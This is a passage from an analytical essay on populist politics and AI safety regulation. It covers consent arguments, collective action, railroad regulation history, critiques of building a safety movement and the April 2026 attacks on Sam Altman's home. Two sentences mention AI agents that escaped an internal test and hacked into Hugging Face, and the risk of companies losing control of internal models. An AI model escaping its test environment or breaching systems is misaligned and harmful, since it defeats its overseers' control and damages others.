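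In April 2026 Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with four specialists, two of whom joined by video from China. The four were Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national committee of experts on AI governance. Sanders told them that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Broadband Breakfast reported that he also cited a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

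A politician who rejected expertise would be unlikely to spend 75 minutes questioning these people. Hawley quotes no AI researchers in his speech, but the government would need specialists to carry out the inspections he wants. In his interview with Becker, Bannon attacks a credentialed elite for its faith in globalisation, but when he turns to AI, he attacks the owners. None of the three argues that people should trust common sense over scientists, as science-related populism would require.

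Sanders is selective, though. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, and Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably a lot higher than 20 percent. The audience would have learned more if Sanders had also invited a researcher who thought these estimates far too high. His staff's jobs report has a similar gap. Rinehart complains that it omits six studies in which AI tools helped the least skilled workers most, in jobs such as customer support and software development. Those studies bear on the report's claim that AI could increase inequality, though they don't show that the workers will keep their jobs.

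Sanders also ignores some of what his own experts tell him. Hinton ended the Georgetown event by stressing that nobody can confidently predict the next decade of AI. A month earlier, Sanders had published a ten-year forecast that included the loss of 3,310,372 fast-food and counter jobs. Xue told the April panel that international AI governance was weak partly because people are uncertain about the risks, a point missing from Sanders's image of a runaway train.

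At the same event, Sanders cited polling that 95 percent of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, which would leave at most 5 percent undecided or in favour. But in Quinnipiac's poll a month earlier, nearly half of adults didn't know enough to say whether AI's leaders represented them. Sanders probably exaggerated how settled public opinion is, as politicians who claim to speak for the people are often tempted to do.

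### Do AI companies profit from the alarm?

Hammer suspects that some company leaders have a selfish reason for joining in the warnings. When Musk called for the industry to slow down, Hammer accused him of "anticompetitive regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its rivals. Strict licensing could have this effect, because a large AI company can afford lawyers and testing teams that a start-up can't. A pause might also help a lagging company catch up.

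But the warnings hurt the companies too. Hammer himself thinks Amodei and Altman have given business schools a case study in how not to sell a product. The theory also doesn't explain why academics such as Krueger say much the same thing.

Bannon believes almost the opposite of Hammer, telling Becker that the industry wants "no regulation at all". Political spending by the companies and their backers suggests that each man is right about some companies. OpenAI's president and the investors Andreessen and Horowitz funded the campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic backed candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic's spending may reflect sincere concern, a hope of shaping the rules, or both, and the donations alone can't show which matters more.

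It is easier to ask who would gain from a particular rule. The charters that Sanders and Casar want companies to obtain could favour established firms, because a newcomer would have to pay for the approval process before earning anything. A permanent ban on superintelligence would stop the largest companies from building a product that several of them are pursuing. Giving half of these companies' stock to the public would not benefit their owners either. If executives are spreading alarm to obtain favourable rules, they have also encouraged some politicians whose proposals would badly hurt their companies.

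Executives are most open to suspicion of self-interest when they predict job losses. Sanders's staff treated several companies' statements about replacing workers as admissions, but many were advertisements. A start-up called Artisan urged firms to "stop hiring humans", and Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told investors that it could cut its customers' driver costs by 24 to 40 percent. Both companies needed people to believe that their technology could replace staff. Hawley similarly cites a chief executive's forecast about white-collar jobs as proof that mass unemployment isn't a "conspiracy theory". Sanders and Hawley draw much of their evidence about jobs from the sales pitches of the technology elite they tell voters not to trust.

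## How could populist appeals strengthen the democratic case for safety rules?

A politician can exaggerate how many jobs AI will destroy and still be right that the public has too little say over it. People who see some good in populist appeals defend the second claim by asking who consented to the risk, who has the power to organise, and which questions the parties have stopped putting to voters.

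### Who consented to the risk?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5 and had asked few, if any, of the eight billion people he might be endangering. The argument has three premises:

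1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that expose them to a serious risk.
2. Building ever more powerful AI exposes almost everyone to a risk of catastrophe.
3. A few companies make those decisions without asking the people at risk.

If these are true, the public has a claim to a say that it doesn't yet have.

The first premise is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Many theorists now apply it to companies too. The harm need not be catastrophic. *The Right to AI* (2025), for example, bases a similar claim on AI's influence over loans and university admissions.

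Häggström puts the risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute. But the second premise could hold even if the risk were much lower, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate up to 2 percent for the sake of what AI might achieve. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If 35 models each carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. Experts can help estimate these risks, but expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept.

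Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology put the third premise more bluntly in a podcast that Daily Maverick quotes, saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". The companies could reply that they publish their principles and sometimes ask the public for advice. Abiri (2026) responds to this argument in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, which discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its models' behaviour. Anthropic's own research had shown that public input could work, but no democratic body had the authority to decide what the constitution should contain, so the public could read the rules but not choose them.

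Requiring consent for risky projects is difficult because consent normally includes a right to refuse. If every person had a veto, large projects of any kind would become impossible, but if a majority could approve a project, the minority would bear a risk it had rejected. Häggström accepts this objection and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. AI came closer to being a central issue in the 2026 midterms, although it probably decided few races.

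Collective consent is more practical than individual consent, but it weakens the argument for strict rules, because voters can also elect a government that lets the companies go ahead. The argument therefore supports public authority over AI rather than any particular law. It also applies across national borders. Dahl recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Americans are only about 4 percent of the people a catastrophe would threaten, so an appeal to "the American people" leaves out nearly everyone entitled to a say.

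The argument does not require the owners to be corrupt. Even kind and honest owners would need the public's permission to take the risk, just as a taxi driver would need his passengers' permission to jump the bridge.

### A few companies against a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson explained why a large public with a common interest often fails to defend it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless something forces them to or rewards them individually. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

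1. A safety law would protect people whether or not they had helped to pass it.
2. One person's help makes almost no difference, so most people have little selfish reason to give it.
3. Each of a few large companies has enough at stake to fight the law, even alone.
4. Anger at a named opponent can bring people into politics who would otherwise have left the work to others.

The conclusion is that populist appeals can partly correct an imbalance of power between the companies and the public.

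Some invented figures show how large the imbalance could be. Suppose defeating a testing law would save six equal companies $6 billion, or $1 billion each. A $10 million campaign that raised the chance of defeat by two percentage points would be worth $20 million to the company that paid for it, even if the other five contributed nothing. Now suppose the law is worth ten times as much, $60 billion, to 300 million citizens, or $200 each. If a weekend of campaigning raised the law's chances by one in a million, it would be worth a fiftieth of a cent to the campaigner. Even if the law were worth $100,000 to each person because it might save their life, the weekend's campaigning would be worth only ten cents.

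Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who take part or punish those who don't. His dictionary entry *Collective action* (2008) gives examples such as unions that make membership a condition of employment and farm groups that collect dues through cooperatives and insurance companies. Anger may work in a similar way, because someone who enjoys shouting at a billionaire's headquarters gets a benefit from the protest that he would miss by staying home. Olson might have disagreed, since he thought altruistic or irrational action on behalf of large groups was usually too rare to matter.

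Anger can also draw attention to an issue. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that business has the greatest advantage on issues the public isn't watching, because officials then defer to its expertise. Groups with less money can win once the public pays attention. He told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, that billionaires give complicated problems a recognisable face. Few people will follow a dispute about how a data centre affects electricity prices, but many know who Altman and Musk are.

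His historical example is the Beef Trust, the group of meatpackers that dominated American food production. Around 200 proposed food hygiene laws failed between 1880 and 1900. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in the packing plants, and Congress regulated the industry that year.

Olson's theory probably underestimates the public's ability to organize. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that women and Black Americans have built much larger movements than small groups such as Armenian-Americans have. A movement needs only enough committed people to get started, and a larger population is more likely to contain them. In the 2026 midterms, the safety and AI populist groups together outspent the industry's allies. Olson's theory can partly explain this. He noted that the group member with the most to gain may pay for a common benefit that everyone else enjoys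 for free, and a few donors with a strong interest in AI safety have paid for much of the campaigning.

A more serious objection is that public anger fades but companies keep lobbying. Culpepper himself describes scandals as temporary interruptions of business dominance. Populists in power also make quiet deals. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but protected its arrangements with German carmakers, which were central to the country's economy. An American president could similarly denounce one AI company and protect another.

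Public anger is most likely to have lasting effects when someone turns it into an institution or a law that is hard to weaken. After the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was found to have taken data from nearly 90 million Facebook users, a California property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, threatened to put privacy rules to a popular vote. Technology companies agreed to a compromise law in 2018. When amendments threatened to weaken the law, he won a second campaign in 2020 for a measure that protected it.

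### Returning a question to the voters

The political theorists Margaret Canovan and Chantal Mouffe offer a more general defence of populism. Canovan argued in *Trust the People!* (1999) that democracy has two faces. The pragmatic one is a set of institutions for settling conflicts peacefully, and the redemptive one is the promise that people can improve their lives by governing themselves. When politics becomes mostly management, populists can appeal to the neglected promise.

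In *For a Left Populism* (2018), Mouffe blames the main centre-left and centre-right parties for agreeing too much about the economy and treating political choices as technical problems for experts. She wants the left to unite different groups against an oligarchy. But she thinks democrats should treat opponents as legitimate adversaries rather than enemies to destroy, which distinguishes her from the anti-pluralists Müller warns about.

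Their case can be put like this:

1. Voters should be able to decide important questions about their common future.
2. Established parties sometimes leave such a question to experts, officials or companies.
3. Populists can win support by raising it again, which forces the other parties to answer.
4. Populism can therefore return to voters a decision that belongs to them.

AI fits the second premise fairly well. For years, most discussion of catastrophic risk took place among researchers, executives and a few officials. According to a review of Laura Grattan's *Populism's Power* (2016), populists' claim to speak for the people against corrupt institutions also draws on popular sovereignty, a core democratic idea.

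There is some evidence that populism aimed at the rich can coexist with pluralism. *When Populism Can Be Good* (Culpepper and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of populist attitude, using about 36,000 survey interviews from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The first concerns political failure, such as the belief that elections don't matter or that a small secret group runs the world, and is associated with negative views of minorities. The second concerns economic unfairness, such as the belief that elites succeed because the system is rigged, and is associated with hostility to billionaires and large corporations but positive views of minorities. Culpepper and Lee call the second kind "good populism", meaning that it supports democracy, not that they agree with its policies.

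However, the same person often holds both attitudes, so a politician who appeals to one may also strengthen the other. Bannon's attack on Musk over H-1B visas combined resentment of a billionaire with resentment of foreign workers. The surveys also show only which attitudes go together, not how a speech against AI billionaires affects its audience.

Even if populists reopen the question, voters may not choose safety regulation. Argentina elected Milei, who promises to keep AI unregulated. Voters may also demand a rule that works badly. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, Culpepper told Kempf (2026) that governments will almost inevitably over-regulate after a scandal, but he expects them to repeal the worst rules later. He prefers this to a system in which the side with the most money always defines good policy. Kempf replied that governments often leave bad rules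 in place and add new ones on top.

In Culpepper's account, populists create pressure for reform, and "policy entrepreneurs" supply the policy details. These are people who have worked on a reform for years and use public outrage to get it passed. For AI, many of them belong to the safety movement.

### Why some safety advocates want a mass movement

The AI safety movement long preferred what its members call the inside game, advising officials and working inside AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this approach with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, and with the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute. But Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU planned to weaken and delay its act. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill requiring safety plans and yearly outside audits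 for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it after heavy industry opposition.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer in spring 2026, argues for broadening the movement to include "normies", people outside the small world of AI researchers and their friends. A March protest in San Francisco against the AI race had drawn at most a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, while anger at AI companies was spreading far beyond them. Alexander McCoy of Humans First said that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that whichever groups had organised would shape the law. He thought safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence without allies who had votes. He traced lost jobs and surveillance to the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few owners have enormous power and no guardrails.

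The idea has also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many safety advocates write. A short post there, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, argues that the populist movement will grow regardless, so AI reformers should work with it despite their "ideological discomfort".

The failures of the inside game don't prove that a mass movement would do better. Trump rescinded Biden's order after winning an election, and a movement associated with the left might have had little influence on him. A Transformer reader raised this problem and gave a counterexample from the right, in which Trump's own supporters helped defeat Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. Bannon similarly helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025. But Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement because he expects it to drop or distort the concern about catastrophe.

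A movement may also take too long. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. But that campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and roughly another three decades to end slavery.

### What farmers' anger did to the railroads

American railroad regulation is a test of all three arguments, because it began with public anger at powerful companies and ended with an expert commission. After the Civil War, Midwestern farmers often had only one railroad to carry their grain, so companies could charge them more for a short trip than for a longer one between cities with competing lines. The farmers had no vote in the companies' decisions and were too scattered to bargain easily.

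The Grange, founded in 1867, helped farmers to organise. Besides politics, it offered members social events and cooperative buying, which resembled the selective incentives that Olson later described. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the "Granger laws", which limited what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. When Illinois's supreme court struck down the state's first railroad law in 1873, angry voters removed the chief justice at the next election.

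Farmers didn't do all this alone. In *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971), the historian George Miller gave much of the credit to merchants in towns that suffered from unfair rates. There were fewer merchants than farmers, and each had more at stake, so Olson's theory predicts they would organise more easily.

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Illinois's limits on the prices of Chicago grain warehouses. It held that a state may regulate private property when the public depends on it, and that people who disliked the rules "must resort to the polls, not to the courts". On the same day it upheld several states' railroad laws. But public anger had faded by then, and the railroads had persuaded Minnesota and Wisconsin to repeal the strictest parts of their laws. Iowa did the same in 1878.

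In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines, which left most railroad traffic without a regulator. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned several kinds of discrimination and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the rules. No more than three of its five members could come from one party, and none could own railroad stock. A movement against an elite had helped to put experts in charge, including the commission's first chairman, Thomas Cooley, a distinguished judge who had briefly managed part of a bankrupt railroad.

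### Did the railroads capture their regulator?

Some railroad men expected to benefit from the commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised the president of the Burlington railroad not to try to abolish it. Olney wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly share the railroads' view as it aged. The courts helped keep it weak. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to set rates.

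Gabriel Kolko went further in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), arguing that many railroads had wanted federal regulation from early on, to end price wars and escape stricter state laws. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), the political scientist Samuel Huntington had found strong signs of capture in a later period. He argued that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and favoured them over their competitors. Railroads had backed a 1935 law that put trucking under the commission, which then limited the entry of new trucking firms. In 1948, with the commission's support, Congress overrode President Truman's veto to exempt joint rate-setting by railroads from antitrust law.

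But the commission sometimes ruled against the railroads. In 1906, after another wave of public anger at big business, Congress let it set maximum rates. When the railroads asked for increases in 1910, Louis Brandeis, a lawyer for the businesses that shipped goods, replied that better management could save the railroads $1 million a day. The commission refused the increases. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), the historian Albro Martin blamed such refusals for the railroads' lack of investment. The commission was therefore strict for at least a decade, while the public was interested and organised customers were watching it closely.

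### Would an AI regulator go the same way?

The closest parallel is the struggle between state and federal rules. The industry group Leading the Future wants a single federal law, much as Kolko believed the railroads did. A federal AI law could protect the public better than a patchwork of state rules, or it could free companies from the strictest states' rules. Preempting state laws would be especially risky if the federal regulator later became friendly to the industry, because the states could no longer step in.

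Farmers who shipped by rail saw the freight charge after every harvest and could complain if it rose. But almost nobody outside an AI company can tell whether its newest model is safer than the last one, and a catastrophe might come without a series of smaller warnings. Popular pressure is therefore likely to work better on data centres, where people can see their electricity bills, than on the testing of advanced models.

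A captured AI regulator could approve a dangerous system, and the harm might be irreversible. A railroad commission that favoured the companies cost customers money, but Congress could eventually correct the mistake, as it did when it deregulated much of the industry in 1980. An AI regulator would also find it hard to stay independent, because many of the people who understand advanced models work for AI companies and own their stock.

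The comparison is even less encouraging because AI companies release new models every few months. The federal act came 16 years after the first Granger laws, and the commission could not set maximum rates until 19 years after that.

The commission's stricter years nevertheless suggest that safety rules would need groups with a reason to keep watching the regulator after a popular movement fades. Brandeis's clients had money at stake in every commission decision, so they kept following its work after most voters had stopped. Unions, insurers and businesses that depend on AI could monitor a safety regulator in the same way if the law gave them access to test results and a right to challenge approvals.

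## How could populist appeals weaken the case for safety rules?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht warned people who fear a catastrophe from AI that building a popular movement would probably hurt their cause. He expected such a movement to get stuck on outdated demands and to have no way of telling whether the danger was falling. The farmers of the Grange had neither problem, because they wanted much the same thing every year, a lower freight bill, and could see from the bill whether they were getting it. Leicht expected that more popular causes would then take over the AI safety movement, and that opponents would use its funding and its most extreme members to discredit everyone who wants rules.

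### Demands that go out of date

Leicht reasons that people join a movement for both a broad idea and a specific demand, so changing the demand can feel like betrayal and split the membership. But useful AI policy keeps changing, depending for example on how close Chinese models are to American ones and how much of a model's ability comes from its training rather than from extra computing when people use it. He names two demands that would already have become unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, and a rule triggered by 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

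A year later, Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence used that same number as the level above which development would have to pause. Experts have made the same choice, so the bill supports Leicht's argument less than it may seem to. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The Act lets the European Commission change the number without a new law, so a movement could campaign for an agency with that power and leave the numbers out of its slogans.

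Leicht's example of a movement with one fixed demand was the Brexit campaign, whose supporters he thought would have been hard to move to another cause. A reader commented on the essay that much of that coalition had since regrouped behind the same leader, now complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement to pause AI could likewise keep enlarging its demands and blame AI elites for each failure. The reader didn't find this reassuring, because ever-growing demands seldom make good policy.

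In 2026 Sanders moved from demanding a data centre moratorium to demanding public ownership and then a ban on superintelligence, all in about six months. Casar soon suggested a narrower ban. Populist politicians can evidently change their demands quickly, though an organisation with thousands of members might find it harder.

Measuring success is a harder problem to solve, because nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, which gave them a reason to move on from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, for instance if a company kept a dangerous model off the market but went on using it internally, where outsiders know less about it. Campaigners can count incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but a year without one wouldn't prove that the larger danger had fallen.

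### Movement capture

Few people will march because of a technical argument about losing control of AI. Leicht therefore expects organisers to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those causes are easier to explain and to act on, so the movement gradually shifts toward them. Politicians make the problem worse, because they can satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" with a law that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

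The usual reply is that extinction risk already gets little public attention, so populist appeals can't draw much away from it. It comes last among people's worries about AI, and the publication Transformer suggested that it might need a coalition of other causes to get onto the agenda. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and cares most about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners would have to take "side roads to get to the destination".

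Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, thinks the climate movement can hold many different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She wasn't sure AI's critics could agree on a single aim, but she suggested to Transformer that they might if they met regularly. Critics of AI have since signed a common text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, although it has 33 principles rather than one aim.

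Leicht's prediction of capture was largely inaccurate for politicians in 2026. Sanders's March bill mentioned extinction in one of its ten findings, but by September losing control of AI was his main argument. The Humans First letter called for tests of the most powerful systems, largely because of the risk of bioweapons and cyberattacks. The prediction was more accurate for voters, whose opposition to local data centres grew in the Annenberg surveys without a matching rise in demand for AI regulation.

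### Do data centre moratoria reduce the risk?

The moratoria under discussion would pause data centre construction rather than AI development, as Leicht pointed out to ChinaTalk in 2026. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. A national halt would still slow them somewhat, because larger training runs need more chips and somewhere to put them. But companies short of capacity would have to choose between serving customers and developing new models. If they chose development, people would see less AI in daily life while the companies built more capable systems in private.

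Leicht worries about that outcome because the worst scenarios involve someone stealing a system that a company uses internally, or the company losing control of it. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

Data centre construction can also move. A county's ban may push a project to the next county, and a national ban may push it abroad, which is why Sanders's bill would also restrict hardware exports. Leicht thinks Australia could add a few gigawatts of capacity fairly quickly. He welcomes the idea of spreading data centres among American allies, but warns against building them in countries that are exposed to drone attacks or might give China access. Training a dangerous model in Australia would not make it safer. American law could still bind the American company that trained it, but the host government would have some power over the machines.

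Jasmine Sun concedes in *AI populism's warning shots* that her friends in the industry are probably right about data centre construction moving elsewhere, but she thinks they miss the point. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no influence over what it builds. "When people feel disempowered, they grasp at whatever leverage they can get," she writes. Brookings similarly describes the data centre as a proxy, because it is the most visible part of AI and so the part that citizens can object to.

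The value of this leverage depends on what people can trade it for. A town can ask for lower bills, quieter cooling or money. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, mentioned a community in Michigan that got its recreation centre upgraded, and he suggested that companies offer every household in a willing town $20,000 a year for ten years. A town council is poorly placed to demand safety tests for a company's next model, because the company would sooner build elsewhere. Local campaigns are therefore likely to win local benefits, and a town that accepts them gives up its leverage. Congress could allow construction in exchange for a safety law, although Sanders's bill would also require that his economic demands be met.

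Leicht expects a broad coalition for a pause to split over what to pause. He thinks that if unemployment reached 10 percent, voters would want companies to stop deploying AI agents but wouldn't much mind if development continued inside the laboratories. People who fear losing control of AI would strongly object to that continued development. The two groups could campaign together to "Pause AI", but they would disagree as soon as someone drafted the bill.

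Policy made by worried officials can miss its target too. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration took up testing largely because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Alarmed banks contacted the Treasury, and senior officials became involved. The resulting arrangements help against hacking, because defenders with early access to a model can repair their software before the model is released. They do little about bioweapons, since nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a model might help design. Working through officials, as Leicht prefers, produced action faster than any movement has, but partly by accident and mostly against hacking.

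### When opponents call the movement fake

Leicht argues that politicians court 5,000 activists because the activists may be a sign of a much larger public mood, not for their 5,000 votes. If donors turn out to have recruited them, the activists are no longer good evidence of that mood, and politicians may start to doubt spontaneous support as well. Leicht thinks the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. PauseAI had also campaigned against the ban, but its role was so much smaller than Bannon's that the ban's supporters couldn't attribute the opposition to organisers.

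Another reader was appalled and asked what right a small group in San Francisco had to decide who may talk about a threat to everyone's children. Leicht answered that he didn't object to people getting involved, only to building their involvement strategically. He added that a movement people really want doesn't need building.

That distinction is hard to maintain. Oliver Kelley, a government clerk, founded the Grange in Washington with a few associates, but that did not make the farmers who joined it any less angry. According to Olson's theory, a large group will seldom organise unless someone puts in the time and money to start it.

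Opponents have made the charges that Leicht predicted. They publicised the links between Humans First, the Center for AI Safety and a Facebook fortune. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicise AI's risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", as Transformer reported. Evidence that these charges did damage is harder to find. Voters went against the industry in nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres, and large majorities still want stricter rules. The industry also pays for campaign groups of its own, which makes the charge an awkward one for it to make. The charge may work better on officials than on voters. Leicht wrote that senior members of the administration were already watching where safety groups got their money.

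He recommends narrow groups that speak for people with an obvious stake, such as unions on work and artists on copyright, rather than a broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to capture or to dismiss as fake. But none of them exists to prevent a catastrophe, so experts would still have to make that part of the case, and they have often lost to the industry.

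### Do radicals hurt the moderates?

Leicht's last worry is that voters will judge respectable safety organisations by the behaviour of the most extreme protesters. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this idea on two other movements, in online experiments with 1,116 and 1,656 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group's aims and tactics varied at random between moderate and radical. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

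In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood. These tactics lowered support for the group that used them by nearly a point on a seven-point scale, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, the radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act on its behalf rose from 49 to 53. The moderates seem to have gained because they looked less extreme by contrast, which led participants to identify with them more.

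Radical aims had no such consistent effect. If AI politics is similar, a demand to ban superintelligence forever won't by itself make a testing law look moderate.

The study's design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents could shrink or even reverse the benefit by convincing people that the groups are the same. Leicht thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable to this argument, because activists and policy organisations are likely to share donors.

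Later experiments on climate protest had conflicting results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French people saw protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and moderate activists gained nothing. Nylund and colleagues found that extreme protest harmed the activists' image but not support for the wider cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Their two samples were much smaller, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain.

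*They're going too far*, which reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment, radicals increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed those actions.

Some safety groups already act in the way that result supports. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said a "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

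### The attacks of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police believe the same man then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Two days later, someone fired shots at Altman's home. Police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, who reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama, and released them while the investigation continued.

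Earlier that month, an attacker had fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had just backed a data centre in his district. Gibson said in a statement reported by The Spokesman-Review that the bullets landed close to the table where his eight-year-old son plays. Nobody was hurt in any of the three attacks.

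#### What is known about motives

Investigators have published evidence of a motive only in Moreno-Gama's case. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He had written about "our impending extinction". Local News Matters' *Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (2026) reported that officers also found a document called "Your Last Warning", which allegedly advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses.

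He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. His lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said the defendant had publicly called for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). The judge granted a request for a mental health evaluation. The district attorney maintained that the attack was targeted.

The note at Gibson's door contained a demand, but police had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported the shooting. It isn't clear whether the writer of the note was angry about AI, billionaires or a building site. No motive has emerged for the second attack on Altman's home.

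#### Did rhetoric contribute?

Moreno-Gama made an argument about extinction in his writings and also expressed contempt for an elite. Sun quotes a post in which he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and told readers, "These people are almost nothing like you." That last remark resembles the moral division in a populist appeal. But the fear of extinction comes from the safety movement's literature, and he had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The published evidence ties him to worries about extinction rather than to any populist politician.

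Sun doesn't hold writing about AI safety responsible for the violence, but she considers violence an expected consequence of it, especially when the writing is more inflammatory. Transformer is less inclined to blame the warnings, noting that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. It suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Both arguments are plausible, and the case of one suspect whose mental health is in dispute isn't enough to decide between them.

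The attacks had no obvious effect on support for regulation, which was about the same in the Annenberg surveys before and after them. The shots at Gibson's house may do more harm by weakening the democratic case for AI rules. That case depends on elected representatives being free to vote as they judge best, including for a data centre, and officials who fear for their children are less free to do so.

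### When opponents become enemies

Anti-pluralism, which treats opponents as enemies, can lead to violence in extreme cases, but it ordinarily does damage by making laws harder to negotiate. A senator who votes against a testing law may have taken the industry's money, or may sincerely believe that the law would help China. A populist who calls every such senator a traitor has no reason to find out the senator's motive, and will find it hard to offer a compromise later. Neither Sanders nor Hawley denies that opponents represent voters, but their harsher followers may.

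Safety rules are especially vulnerable to political polarisation because they have to outlast the government that makes them. Biden's executive order on AI didn't survive the change of president. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. Populists have pushed both towards and away from a partisan split. Democratic ads tied AI companies to Trump's donors, while Bannon's support for testing makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a left-wing cause.

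Distrust can also spread from the owners of AI companies to the people who would enforce the rules. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77 percent of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. The post treats this distrust as something a movement could build on, but a regulator would be part of the government that people distrust. Many of its testers would have worked for AI companies or for groups funded by technology fortunes, so a populist speaker could easily portray them as part of the elite. So far, most people want independent experts to test AI. Europe's experience with genetically modified crops suggests what might happen if people stopped believing the test results.

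### Europe's genetically modified crops

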